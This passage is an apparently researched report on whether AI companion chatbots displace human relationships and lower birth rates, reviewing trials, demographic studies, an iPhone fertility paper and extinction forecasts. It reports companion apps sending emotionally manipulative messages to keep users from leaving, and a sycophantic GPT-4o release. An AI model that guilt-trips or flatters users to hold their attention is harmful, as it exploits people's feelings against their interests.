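| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | 14 days without AI or 1 | Less loneliness and more contact without AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people would otherwise have done with the time. Chatting with a chatbot works better than watching YouTube in the short run, about as well as playing word games over three weeks, and worse than chatting with another student over two weeks. A widower with nobody to text and a student in a hall of residence could use the same app in the same way, but only the student would miss much time with other people.

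The kind of user also matters. Most people in the Replika trial did not particularly want an AI companion and stopped using it as soon as they could. Zhang and colleagues studied people who had chosen to use Character.AI, half of whom had used it for over a year. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness most among people who had had a ChatGPT account longest, though the effect did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. If the effects take years to develop, a three-week trial of new users will miss them.

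The experiments can show what caused a change, but they last only weeks. The surveys last a year but don't assign participants at random, which leaves the cause uncertain. De Freitas, who is more optimistic about AI companions than Dunn, agrees that the question of whether they replace human relationships urgently needs more rigorous research.

Together, the studies make it likely that selection occurs, and fairly likely that AI also displaces a little human contact. I put more weight on the deactivation trial than on the surveys, but it tested the loss of a general assistant. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on people devoted to an AI companion.

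### The case for chatbot romance

The most developed version of the complement hypothesis is Sotala's essay *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023), written before most of this evidence existed. Sotala took seriously the worry that people who fall in love with a chatbot will stop dating. He disclosed that he worked for a company that makes coaching chatbots, though its product was for discussing work.

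Sotala mainly argues that loneliness doesn't always push people to look for a partner. Someone can be so lonely that dating seems hopeless, and desperation tends to put others off. If a chatbot eased the loneliness, rejection would be less frightening and the person might do better at dating. He compares this to hunger, where a starving person thinks only of food but someone who has eaten can be patient. He also thinks the early obsession many users describe is more like infatuation than addiction, and will fade once they have had enough.

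He adds that talking to a good listener might make people better listeners. One of his examples is a man called Scott, who said the unconditional support of his AI girlfriend, Sarina, made him want to treat his wife the same way and had kept his family together.

Sotala argues that AI companions would leave unmet the needs that only a human can meet, so people would keep looking for someone to meet them. He suggests that a chatbot may be more like a pet than a rival spouse, since many people love their dogs and few of them stop dating because of it.

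Some evidence supports this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 experiment, also from Dunn's laboratory, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who rehearsed it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. In a five-week trial that Guingrich and Graziano review, people who talked to a chatbot about their lives every day grew more attached to it, but they also reported liking time with other people more as the weeks passed.

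Rehearsing one conversation is still far from finding a partner, and the hunger comparison could weaken Sotala's argument. A person who has eaten may be more patient, but is also less likely to go out for dinner. Chatbots could likewise make lonely people calmer, or merely less motivated to seek human relationships, and the year-long surveys so far slightly favour the second possibility.

In the discussion of *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that companies would build whichever chatbots kept users hooked, as Facebook had done with its feeds. The essay's defender, apparently Sotala himself, replied that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, whereas anyone can switch to a better chatbot. Users could also comfortably admit their overuse to a chatbot that accepts everything they say.

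He was less confident by 2025. OpenAI had briefly released an absurdly flattering version of GPT-4o, and thousands of users had loved it. He now thought a surprisingly large share of people might believe a flattering chatbot was good for them. People who are proud of a bad habit don't have shame as a reason to give it up.

De Freitas has since described evidence that companies do try to keep users from leaving. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to end a conversation, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages made people stay longer. De Freitas argues that they work by making users feel responsible for the AI. He also argues that people might then give it care they would otherwise have given to friends or family, and he proposes experiments to test this prediction.

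### Nobody has measured dating or marriage

All of these studies measure loneliness, well-being or general contact with other people, but not whether AI users go on fewer dates, form fewer couples, marry later or separate more often. The birth-rate argument depends on those outcomes.

The total time a person spends with others is a poor guide to whether AI companions are replacing human relationships, because someone with a full social life could have an AI partner at home and never look for a human one.

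At the start of Zhang and colleagues' study, 59% of the Character.AI users were in a romantic relationship. Of the users who still used chatbots a year later, fewer than 4% described their chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner, about the same share as at the start. Among users who started at a similar level of engagement, single people were no more engaged after a year than people with partners. So even on a platform known for role-play, most people don't seem to use a chatbot in place of a partner. However, the researchers didn't report how many relationships began or ended during the year.

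Folk and Dunn asked participants about breakups and new relationships, but used the answers to account for outside stresses, not to test whether chatbots affect relationships. Hedrih reports that people who went through a breakup felt less connected four months later but didn't use chatbots more. The lack of an increase in chatbot use is a little surprising if people commonly use AI to replace a lost partner.

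A study of whether AI companions affect how many people form couples would need to follow many single people in their twenties and thirties for several years. It would also need to separate the effect of AI from that of people's earlier success or failure in dating. Researchers could do this by following people who gain or lose access to a companion for reasons beyond their control, such as a company withdrawing a feature or a government restricting it. Until someone does such a study, claims that AI companions are reducing the number of couples are guesswork.

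### From a small effect to near-total replacement

The measured effects are far smaller than the argument requires. If users spend an average of three hours a day with other people, with a standard deviation of two hours (round numbers for illustration), an effect of 0.17 standard deviations would be about 20 minutes a day. For the argument to hold, nearly everyone would have to lose nearly all of the relationships that lead to children, but only about 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship.

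However, an average can hide large differences between users. An average loss of 20 minutes from three hours might mean that every user sees people for 20 minutes less, or that one user in nine gives up human company completely and the rest don't change. The first would probably have little effect on how many couples form, but the second could have a large effect among users. Zhang and colleagues say that the effects are unlikely to be the same for everyone, but no study has yet identified a group that withdraws entirely or estimated its size.

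Studies of individuals could also miss effects that appear only when many people use AI companions at once. One of Sotala's critics argued that if fewer people look for human partners, those still looking have fewer to choose from, and some may settle for AI too. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that when a man spends his evenings with a chatbot, his friends lose his company whether or not they use one. An experiment on a few hundred strangers scattered across the United States can't detect such effects.

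Better AI might close some of the gap. In a 2021 study of an older chatbot called Mitsuku, also covered in Guingrich and Graziano's review, 118 people liked it less the more they talked to it, and after three weeks they didn't regard it as a friend. By 2025, participants in the five-week trial were becoming more attached to chatbots. The student trial used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind today's best. The medium may also matter. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which both the benefits and the damage were greater when people met their companion through augmented reality, which places a virtual character in the user's surroundings, than through text alone.

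How far AI companions can replace human relationships depends partly on why chatbots currently do worse than people. If the problem is poor memory or the lack of a face, engineers can probably fix it. If Li is right that people need to be needed, making chatbots more empathetic won't help, since Sam already showed more empathy than the students did. But that need may not protect human relationships. The companion apps in De Freitas's audit already act as though they need their users, and a more convincing version might make people feel that they matter, which Sam failed to do.

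Other advantages of human company are harder to copy. A friend can introduce you to other friends, and a partner can share the rent and raise a child with you. Robots might eventually provide some of these advantages, including touch, housework and help in old age, but none of these studies tested a robot. A robot good enough to make most people stop wanting human partners would be very different from the products researchers have studied, so the small effects measured so far are weak evidence about what it would do.

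## Do fewer relationships lead to fewer births?

Nobody has yet measured whether AI companions stop people from finding partners. Even if they do, the birth-rate argument also requires that fewer couples lead to fewer children. Demographers know a good deal about that link, because people in rich countries began forming couples later and less often long before AI companions existed.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that women who live with a partner for most of their fertile years have 2.4 children on average, and that other women have 0.4. If 85% of women have partners, the average for all women is 0.85 × 2.4 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 2.1, which is about replacement level. The average falls as fewer women have partners:

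| Share of women with partners | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| 85% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.8 |
| 0% | 0.4 |

In this example, each fall of ten percentage points in the share of people with partners lowers fertility by 0.2 children per woman. About 7% of Americans under 30 use chatbots for companionship. If all of them would otherwise have found partners but now never did, fertility would fall by 0.14 children per woman. The true effect of today's use must be much smaller, since some of these people already have partners and many others will find one.

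The example assumes that partnered women still average 2.4 children each when fewer women have partners. But the first people to stop looking for a partner may be those who were least keen on having children. Suppose the share with partners falls from 85% to 50%, and the women who drop out would have averaged 1.8 children with a partner. The average across all women then falls to 1.6 instead of 1.4, because the remaining couples are the ones who want larger families.

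### How much of the decline comes from less coupling

*Fewer Couples, Fewer Births* (Chiocchio and Garstenauer, 2026) does a similar calculation with real data from the United States and eight European countries. It splits the change in fertility between 2005 and 2020 into the part that comes from changes in the share of women who live with a partner, married or not, and the part that comes from changes in birth rates among women with partners and among women without.

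For each age group, they multiplied the change in the share of women with partners by the average gap in birth rates between partnered and unpartnered women. The first part is the sum of these results. In the invented example, the share fell from 85% to 75% and the average gap was 2.0 children, so the first part is a loss of 0.2 children. The second part is the rest of the total change.

Their surveys measured births poorly in some countries, especially France and Italy, so they also rescaled the results to match official birth statistics. The table gives the rescaled figures, in children per woman, for women aged 20 to 44. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

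| Country | Total change | From changes in coupling | From birth rates within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| United States | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Spain | −0.13 | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| France | −0.12 | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Sweden | −0.10 | −0.23 | +0.13 |
| Italy | −0.07 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Austria | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Poland | +0.18 | −0.10 | +0.27 |
| Germany (to 2017) | +0.22 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

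Less coupling accounts for a little over 40% of the American decline in births per woman and almost 60% of the Norwegian one. In Spain, France, Sweden and Italy, it accounts for more than the whole decline, because birth rates within the two groups, coupled and uncoupled women, rose on balance. In Poland and Germany, births per woman rose despite less coupling. Austria is the only country where changes in coupling added births.

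Higher figures for the United States come from counting only marriage. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) attributes 70% of the fall in children per adult to fewer people being married and 30% to married people having fewer children. Among Americans aged 25 to 44, the married share fell from 64% to 54% between 2003 and 2024, while the average number of children living with each married adult fell only from 1.66 to 1.55. But some unmarried people were living with a partner and having children, so the figure of about 40% is a better guide to the effect of having no partner at all.

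In Finland, about 75% of the fall in first births after 2010 happened within couples, according to an estimate by Hellstrand, Nisén and Myrskylä that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite. Population Europe, a network of demographic research centres, reports that the same researchers also found fewer marriages and more break-ups among cohabiting couples. Couples who stay together and decide against children don't fit the usual concern that AI partners will replace human ones, although a person who spends every evening with a chatbot might also have fewer children with their partner.

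*The increasing importance of changes in nuptiality*, a study of low-fertility Asian societies, reports that births there first fell mostly because married couples had fewer children, while later and fewer marriages have mattered more since. Few children in these societies are born outside marriage, so people who don't marry rarely have any.

Births can also recover when couples form. South Korea's births rose in 2024 and 2025 after a long decline. KIHASA, a state research institute, attributes the rise partly to couples marrying after postponing their weddings during the pandemic, and also to a larger number of women in their early thirties and more births within marriage.

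Coupling also helps explain differences between countries. Nishikido, Cui and Esteve compared Sweden with Spain, where women have fewer first births before 30. They found that 74% of that gap came from differences in how many women had partners.

### Childlessness and delay

People who never find a partner usually have no children, while people who find one late may have fewer than they wanted. *The role of childlessness in changes in cohort fertility* (Ermisch, 2026) examines how much childlessness and smaller families have each contributed to changes in fertility. It compares women born in 1960 with women born in the late 1970s. Both groups have finished having children, so the timing of births doesn't affect the results.

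Rising childlessness accounts for 71% of the fertility decline in Spain, 64% in Japan and 40% in Taiwan, but only 10% in Ireland, where the decline came mostly from mothers having fewer children. In South Korea, childlessness rose from about 5% among women born in the early 1960s to 26% among those born in the late 1970s, enough to explain the whole decline. It explains only about a tenth of an earlier decline in China. Among the eight countries with the largest declines in the main comparison, childlessness accounts for 58% of the decline on average, weighted by population.

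Many of these women wanted children. Ermisch cites a study of British women born in 1970 who were childless at 30 but intended to have a child. Almost a third were still childless at 42, often after a break-up or another unexpected event had delayed them until they were less fertile. An AI companion could therefore reduce births by delaying relationships, even among people who still want a human partner. A woman who spends three contented years with a chatbot in her early thirties may still find a husband, but have one child instead of two, or none.

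These calculations can't show that less coupling caused the decline in births, as Chiocchio and Garstenauer acknowledge. Someone who doesn't want children has less reason to find a partner, so a decline in the desire for children could reduce both coupling and births. If so, giving everyone a partner would restore fewer births than the table suggests. Still, less coupling probably caused at least part of the decline, given the British women who wanted children but didn't have them and the Korean births that followed delayed weddings.

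### Smartphones as a precedent

The nearest precedent for AI companions is the smartphone, which also gave people something absorbing to do alone at any hour. American birth rates began a long fall after 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad-Based Across Education Levels*, American women aged 15 to 44 had 53.1 births per 1,000 in 2025, down 23% from 2007. The timing alone is weak evidence that smartphones caused the fall, because a severe recession began the same year.

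Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, studied births in US counties that got the iPhone at different times. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, which reached some counties and not others. Myers and Hooper compared 914 "treated" counties, where AT&T covered more than 90% of people, with 1,399 "control" counties, where it covered less than 10%, and left out the 794 in between. Since pregnancy lasts about nine months, they looked for effects on births from 2008 onwards.

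Between 2007 and 2011, teenage birth rates fell by 26.0% in the treated counties and 13.8% in the control counties. The whole difference can't be attributed to the iPhone. On average, 66% of people in a treated county lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in a control county, and birth rates may have been falling faster in cities for other reasons.

Myers and Hooper adjusted for this in two ways. In one analysis, they gave more weight to the control counties that most resembled the treated ones in how urban they were, their Black and Hispanic populations, and how they voted. In the other, they weighted the control counties so that their birth rates before 2008 followed the same path as those in the treated counties. In both, they measured how far the two groups' birth rates diverged after the iPhone arrived.

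The first method implies that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5% at ages 15 to 19 and 3.2% at ages 20 to 24. The second implies reductions of 8.0% and 6.6%. For women aged 25 to 39, the estimated reductions range from 1.0% to 3.6%, and some could easily be due to chance.

They then estimated what the national birth rate would have been without the iPhone. The actual rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2011, and they attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of those births, or 33 to 52% of the decline, to the iPhone. Reductions of a few per cent can make up such a large share because the whole decline was only about 9%. The estimate also includes extra births that women over 30 would have had without the iPhone, since birth rates at those ages had been rising.

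As a check, Myers and Hooper repeated the comparison for counties with good coverage from Verizon and Sprint, which did not offer the iPhone until 2011. If birth rates were falling faster wherever mobile coverage was good, they should have fallen faster in these counties too. They report no effect for women under 25 in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, after Android smartphones had reached both networks, teenage births in those counties had fallen as well.

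The study can't show how phones might have reduced births. Myers and Hooper suggest that people may have spent less time together in person, watched pornography instead of having sex, or found information about contraception and abortion more easily. The long-term trend in national surveys is consistent with the first explanation. Outside work and class, Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024. But these surveys couldn't show whether the change was greater where the iPhone arrived first.

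In another paper, *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026), Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used differences in terrain to study how internet coverage affected teenage births. Broadband and 4G networks cost more to build on rugged ground, so flat counties tended to get better coverage for a reason with no obvious connection to teenage pregnancy. The researchers estimate that ten extra percentage points of 4G coverage increased the fall in teenage birth rates between 2003 and 2018 by about 10 percentage points, and that the same increase in broadband coverage increased it by about 19 points. They found a similar effect of mobile coverage on teenage conceptions in England and Wales, which makes an explanation based only on American policy less likely.

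The proposed explanation is a tipping point at which so many teenagers socialise by phone that the rest have less reason to go out, because their friends won't be there. In-person socialising among American teenagers roughly halved while their digital leisure roughly tripled. With less unsupervised time together, they had fewer unintended pregnancies.

Only *Wide and Shallow* tests whether phones reduced coupling as well as births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used the same hills to compare women born between 1985 and 1995, and estimate that full 4G coverage at ages 18 to 25 reduced the share who had ever married by 34 percentage points. This estimate is hard to believe, because the share of all Americans aged 25 to 44 who were married fell by only 10 points over two decades. The youngest women were also still in their twenties, so some had probably only postponed marriage.

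The same paper estimates that holding the price of phones at its 2007 level would have prevented 43% of the fall in American fertility. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the trends it was meant to explain, so it shows that phones could account for much of the decline if the model is right, but adds little evidence that they did.

### Objections to the iPhone study

The demographer Dowd (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the iPhone study in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* She thinks smartphones have probably affected family life over the past twenty years, but doubts that the study's method can measure the effect. AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. The typical household income was about $74,000 in the treated counties and $56,300 in the control counties, and counties that differ so much in wealth and population density are likely to differ in many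 other ways.

Reweighting helps only if some control counties resemble the treated ones, and few did. The first method gave a handful of them so much weight that its 1,399 control counties provided only as much statistical information as 77 equally weighted ones. Myers and Hooper report this and trust their second method more. But Dowd points out that the second method matched counties on only a few years of fairly flat birth rates, so they could look alike before 2008 by chance.

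The recession is a more serious problem. It began in December 2007, and the housing crash was especially severe in cities, where AT&T had most of its coverage. Myers and Hooper adjusted for local unemployment, poverty, income and house prices in some of their analyses. Dowd replies that the same economic shock may have affected births differently in rich cities and poor rural areas. She proposes a good test, which is to check whether AT&T coverage also predicts things the iPhone shouldn't affect, such as foreclosures and drug overdoses. If it does, the birth results probably reflect the recession too.

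*My take on that iPhone fertility paper* (2026), a post on an economics blog, points to other changes that could have affected cities and rural areas differently. Hispanic immigration slowed after the recession, and in 2009 the government let 17-year-olds buy the morning-after pill without a prescription. Over the longer period from 2007 to 2017, fertility also fell more in large cities (18%) than in rural counties (12%).

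Dowd also disputes the checks on other phone companies. She agrees that Verizon coverage had no apparent effect on births among women under 25, but finds significant falls among women aged 25 to 39, at a time when Verizon had neither the iPhone nor Android. For Sprint, she reads the results as a significant fall at ages 20 to 24, where Myers and Hooper report none. The abstract calls these tests "null", which is too strong for Verizon at ages 25 to 39 and disputed for Sprint at ages 20 to 24.

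Another problem is that few people had iPhones at first. The blog post cites the economist Tyler Cowen's estimate that 1.6% of American adults had one in 2008 and 5.5% in 2010. The first model cost $499 plus a two-year contract, had no App Store for its first year, and was too slow for reliable video. Yet the second method already shows a sizeable drop in teenage births in 2008. Most babies born that year were conceived in 2007, when few teenagers can have owned an iPhone.

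Myers and Hooper anticipated this objection and argue that a phone also affects its owner's friends, because a party that doesn't happen can't lead to a pregnancy for anyone who would have gone. By May 2011, about 14% of women and 15% of men aged 20 to 24 in areas with AT&T coverage had an iPhone. If people paired up at random, at least one partner had an iPhone in about 27% of couples. Births at these ages were 3.7% to 10.1% lower by 2011, depending on the method. If iPhones affected only the couples who had one, the birth rate in those couples would have to have fallen by 14% to 37% to account for the whole drop.

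That is a large effect for an early iPhone, and it may need to be even larger, because the calculation assumes that people pair at random. If iPhone owners paired only with each other, about 15% of couples would have had one, and births among those couples would have had to fall by between a quarter and two thirds. Effects on friends without iPhones could explain some of the decline, but nobody has measured them. Dowd says Myers and Hooper have responded to early feedback online, though they don't appear to have published a formal reply to her objections.

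The objections leave little reason to trust the figure of 33 to 52%. A smaller effect is still plausible, especially since the study based on hills also found an effect in the same direction, without relying on AT&T or on the recession years alone. But that study has a similar weakness, because hilly counties differ from flat ones in more than phone signal.

### What carries over to AI

If smartphones did reduce births, they did so simply by leading people to stay in more often. AI could have a similar effect, and it could reach far more users than AI romance does, because most people who use AI have no romantic interest in it. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT and saw slightly more of others suggests that something similar may already be happening on a small scale.

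Part of the tipping mechanism may also apply to chatbots, because going out becomes less rewarding if your friends stay at home with theirs. But a chatbot doesn't become better company when your friends get one, whereas a phone became more useful to teenagers as their friends got phones.

The teenage births are a much poorer guide. Many of them were unintended, and a technology that keeps teenagers apart can prevent such births without affecting how many children people eventually plan to have. Less sex also doesn't seem to explain most of the national decline. In surveys that Myers and Hooper cite, the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month barely changed between 2002 and the late 2010s, while the share using contraception rose from 84% to 94%. AI might well continue that trend by giving good advice about contraception, but that would not involve replacing relationships.

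Teenage births are also now so rare in the United States that even if they stopped, the effect on population would be small. In 2007, American women aged 15 to 19 had 41.5 births per 1,000, which added about 0.21 to the total fertility rate. By 2024 the rate for that age group had fallen by 70%, so it now adds only about 0.06.

The change among women in their late twenties is more relevant to AI companions. The share of women aged 25 to 29 who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61% over the same period. Many people form couples and have planned children at these ages, so any further fall would matter more to future population. The iPhone study found only a small effect on births in this age group, of 1.0% to 1.3%.

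Phones also bring people together. A writer for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, cites research showing that more than half of new American couples in 2021 met online. She also notes that most of Italy's fertility decline came before smartphones and that teenage dating in America began to fall in the early 1990s. She argues that people would find it harder to form couples if phones disappeared, and she hopes AI will make better matches than today's dating apps.

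Many of those couples might have met some other way, though. *Wide and Shallow* describes a study which found that Tinder's spread through American colleges led to more casual sex but not to more lasting relationships. Unlike an AI matchmaker, an AI companion that is meant to be the relationship isn't designed to bring two people together, so its effect on coupling could be worse than a phone's.

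### Having children without a partner

The invented example gives unpartnered women 0.4 children each, but that number could rise. Sotala, who defended chatbot romance, has argued that births wouldn't necessarily fall even if most people had AI lovers. In many periods, he says, people married mainly to have children, and love was a separate matter. Some people now choose to raise a child with a friend, and he knows at least two such pairs. He expects more people to do this if AI meets their romantic needs, and suggests that their children might have more stable homes because the parents would have no romantic relationship that could break down.

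People can have children without a romantic partner, but this would have to become very common to keep the population stable. If half of women had partners and 2.4 children each, the other half would need an average of 1.8. If only 20% had partners, the rest would need about 2.0. Co-parents also have to find each other, agree on how to raise a child and cooperate for nearly twenty years. People who had given up only romance could do that, but it would probably be hard for people who had given up most human company, as the extinction argument assumes.

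So far, births outside marriage haven't made up for the decline in marriage. Chiocchio and Garstenauer found that the total fertility rate of unmarried American women fell from 1.1 to 0.9 between 2005 and 2020, while that of married women stayed at about 3.1. The unmarried figure includes women living with a partner, so women without a partner have even fewer children.

A woman can already have a child without a partner by using donated sperm. A single man needs an egg donor and a surrogate, which costs far more. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes how clinics use AI to choose embryos and plan fertility treatment, which could raise success rates and lower costs. But Adserà warns that the benefits may go mainly to people who can already afford treatment.

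Raising a child alone is harder than conceiving one without a partner, because a single parent has to feed, wash and comfort the child for years while earning a living. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan estimated that within a decade machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks. The estimate was 44% for housework and 28% for care. Help on that scale might persuade some single people to have a child, and some couples to have another.

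Artificial wombs would remove the need for pregnancy, but nobody has yet grown a human baby outside the body from conception to birth. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, which replaced only the last part of a pregnancy. A full artificial womb would let a single man have a child without a surrogate, but he would still have to want a child and find the time to raise it.

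These methods make it very unlikely that births would stop altogether just because people no longer formed couples, but births could still fall well below replacement level. Single women have been able to use donated sperm for decades, yet most who don't find a partner still have no children.

### Could AI companions raise births?

Elon Musk predicted on X in August 2025 that AI will increase the birth rate. He called the prediction counter-intuitive and said his company, xAI, would program its AI to have that effect. He gave no evidence, and he has a commercial reason to play down the worry that AI will reduce births, because xAI sells an AI companion.

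The prediction could be right. An AI companion could urge its user to go on dates, help a couple through an argument, or reassure someone nervous about becoming a parent. People who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to go ahead with it, and the same might be true of asking someone out. But a company that earns money from the time users spend with its companion would lose some of that time whenever a user fell in love with a person or had a baby.

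No published study appears to have measured how AI companions affect births. Adserà's essay lists four ways AI could affect fertility (through jobs, reproductive medicine, dating algorithms and the information people see about parenthood), but companions aren't among them.

Researchers can't yet tell from national birth statistics whether chatbot companionship reduces births. If the 7% of young Americans who use chatbots for companionship had a quarter fewer births as a result, total births would fall by less than 2%, about as much as the American birth rate has fallen in a typical year since 2007. Researchers would have to follow individual users for years, because a woman who gave up dating for a chatbot at 22 in 2023 is now only 25, younger than the average American first-time mother.

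## Could low birth rates end the human species?

Even if AI companions pushed births far below replacement level in every country, and births stayed there, humanity would probably take centuries to die out because it would start with more than eight billion people.

### How long the decline would take

If fertility never changes, a simple formula gives the size of the population after t years:

population after t years = population today × (fertility ÷ 2.1)^(t ÷ 30)

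If women have 1.4 children each, two thirds of the replacement level of 2.1, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before. Women have children at an average age of roughly 30, so a world of 8.2 billion people would have about 5.5 billion after 30 years and 3.6 billion after 60.

| Children per woman | Years to halve | Years to fall to 100 million | Years to fall to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
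| 1.8 | 135 | 860 | 2,650 |
| 1.4 | 51 | 330 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 37 | 240 | 730 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 140 | 420 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 80 | 250 |

South Korea's fertility rate is now about 0.8 children per woman. The bottom row, 0.4, is the rate in the invented example where no woman lives with a partner. If the whole world dropped to that rate tomorrow, the population would fall to 10,000 in about 250 years, according to the formula.

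The formula ignores age structure, so it shrinks the population too fast at first. People who are already alive go on living however few babies are born. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, projected the world's population as if births had stopped completely in 2024, applying today's death rates to each five-year age group and assuming that nobody lives past 110. About 4.5 billion people would still be alive in 2064 and 480 million in 2104, and the last would die by 2134. The table's figure of 100 million people after 80 years at 0.4 children per woman must therefore be too low, since even a world with no births would have several times that many. Over several centuries the error matters much less, because correcting it only delays the decline by some decades.

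The United Nations' main projection puts world fertility at 1.84 births per woman in 2100. Swanson and Tayman point out that even this rate would lead to extinction if it lasted forever, but the formula gives about 3,100 more years before the population falls to 10,000. Whether low fertility could end the species therefore depends on how low it falls, how long it lasts and whether it is universal.

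### What the long-run forecasts assume

Swanson and Tayman also made a forecast that ends in extinction by 2394. They assumed that the number of children under five per adult aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, would keep falling by the same percentage every five years. In this forecast, the population would be 2.8 billion in 2124, 363 million in 2174, 17 million in 2224 and fewer than 2,000 by 2324.

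A drop of 7.5% every five years leaves about a fifth of the original figure after one century and 4% after two. If fertility fell at the same rate, there would be about one child for every ten women by the 2220s, far fewer than in any country today. Swanson and Tayman defend the forecast by arguing that countries with low fertility are unlikely to rise back above replacement level, and that fertility elsewhere will keep falling. Both may be true, but neither implies that births will keep falling until there are almost none. New Scientist (2025) reported a similar objection, that the forecast extrapolates centuries ahead from five years of data.

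Swanson's follow-up, *A Regionally-Based Probabilistic Forecast of Human Extinction*, extends recent trends separately for five regions. It projects that Asia will empty first, in 2280, and Oceania last, after 2415. It also gives a population range for each date, such as 1,058 to 1,281 people in 2415. A range that narrow can only assume that the trends continue for four centuries, so it leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether they will.

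Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, were more careful to distinguish what would happen under given assumptions from what they expected to happen. They used the United Nations' figures up to 2100, then assumed that every country's fertility would move by 3% every five years toward a chosen level and stay there. They also let life expectancy rise to 100, which makes little difference because most of the extra years come after people have had their children.

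If the assumed fertility rate is 1.2 births per woman, about the rate in East Asia today, the world's population falls to a billion in 2340 and 500 million in 2380. If the rate is 1.4, it falls to a billion in 2370. At 1.2, there would be about 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Spears and colleagues don't project the population all the way to extinction. They say their method wasn't designed for very small populations and can't show what people would do in one.

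In modelled scenarios where fertility recovers to replacement level, humanity avoids extinction. The population settles at about 8 billion if the recovery starts in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it starts in 2175, after fertility has fallen very low.

Spears and colleagues cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement level in 2250, and the same chance for 2300. They also looked at 27 countries where women born since 1950 have averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. The average has not since returned to 2 in any of them. This is good evidence that low fertility can last more than a generation or two, but weaker evidence that it can last ten, since no country has had low fertility for nearly that long. Geruso and Spears (2023) stress that a few centuries of the birth rates most people already live with would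 be enough to cause depopulation, without a plague or other disaster.

### Checking the forecast of 100 million people

Kak forecasts a world population of 100 million by "2300 or 2380". By the formula, the population would fall that far by 2300 if women averaged about 1.3 children each from now on, and by 2380 if they averaged about 1.45.

Neither rate is outlandish. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives figures of about 1.3 for Italy and Japan. But world fertility is still about 2.25, so it would have to drop by two fifths at once and never recover. If it fell towards 1.2 more slowly, as Spears and colleagues assume, the world would still have 500 million people in 2380, five times Kak's number. The population would by then be halving about every 40 years, so it would reach 100 million around 2470.

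Other projections are higher still. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov's *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* projects 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 if fertility is about 1.5. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes a study that projects 2 to 26 billion people in 2300. Kak's number is therefore possible but extreme.

A population of 100 million is still far from extinction. If fertility stayed at 1.3 children per woman, it would take almost another six centuries to fall to 10,000 people.

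### The "Empty Planet" model

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2020), the economist Charles Jones examines what a shrinking population would do to living standards. He starts from the common view among economists that people get richer in the long run by discovering new ideas, and that more people discover more ideas. While the population grows, ideas and incomes can grow without limit. In the outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet, the population shrinks at a steady rate, each generation adds fewer ideas than the last, and incomes level off while the number of people heads toward zero.

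In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of people. Suppose incomes now grow by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1.35% a year, the rate at 1.4 children per woman. All future growth then adds up to 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74, on a logarithmic scale, so incomes level off at e^0.74, or about 2.1, times today's level.

Jones's result describes what happens if births stay low. It doesn't make low births more likely, since people twice as rich as today's could presumably afford children. The model is a stronger reason to doubt that new technology will rescue a shrinking population, because fewer people would invent less. The economist Robin Hanson shares Jones's worry, but in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* he makes an exception for a world with "full AGI", meaning AI that can do all the work people do, including research.

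### When very few people are left

The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide to what happens in a tiny population. A country of 50 million will almost certainly have about as many girls as boys, but in a village with six couples, all the children might be boys.

Cuaresma and colleagues studied this kind of bad luck by simulating the descendants of a single couple. In their model, the number of children each woman has varies randomly around an average, and each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. In the main version, nobody dies before having children, so replacement level is exactly 2. A family line ends when a generation has no males or no females. They concluded that women must average more than 2.7 children for a line to have any chance of lasting forever.

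The paper says that this finding applies to family lines and small, isolated groups, and that extinction is not an immediate issue for developed countries because their populations are so large. Most family lines can die out while a country's population stays the same size, much as surnames disappear even in growing countries. Fortune (2025) took the finding to mean that "humans in most countries face extinction", which the paper doesn't claim.

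The 2.7 threshold is doubtful even for a single couple's descendants. When Cuaresma and colleagues ran 100 simulations at 2.1 children per woman, 94 family lines died out within 20 generations, but the other six kept growing, which shouldn't happen if extinction is certain below 2.7.

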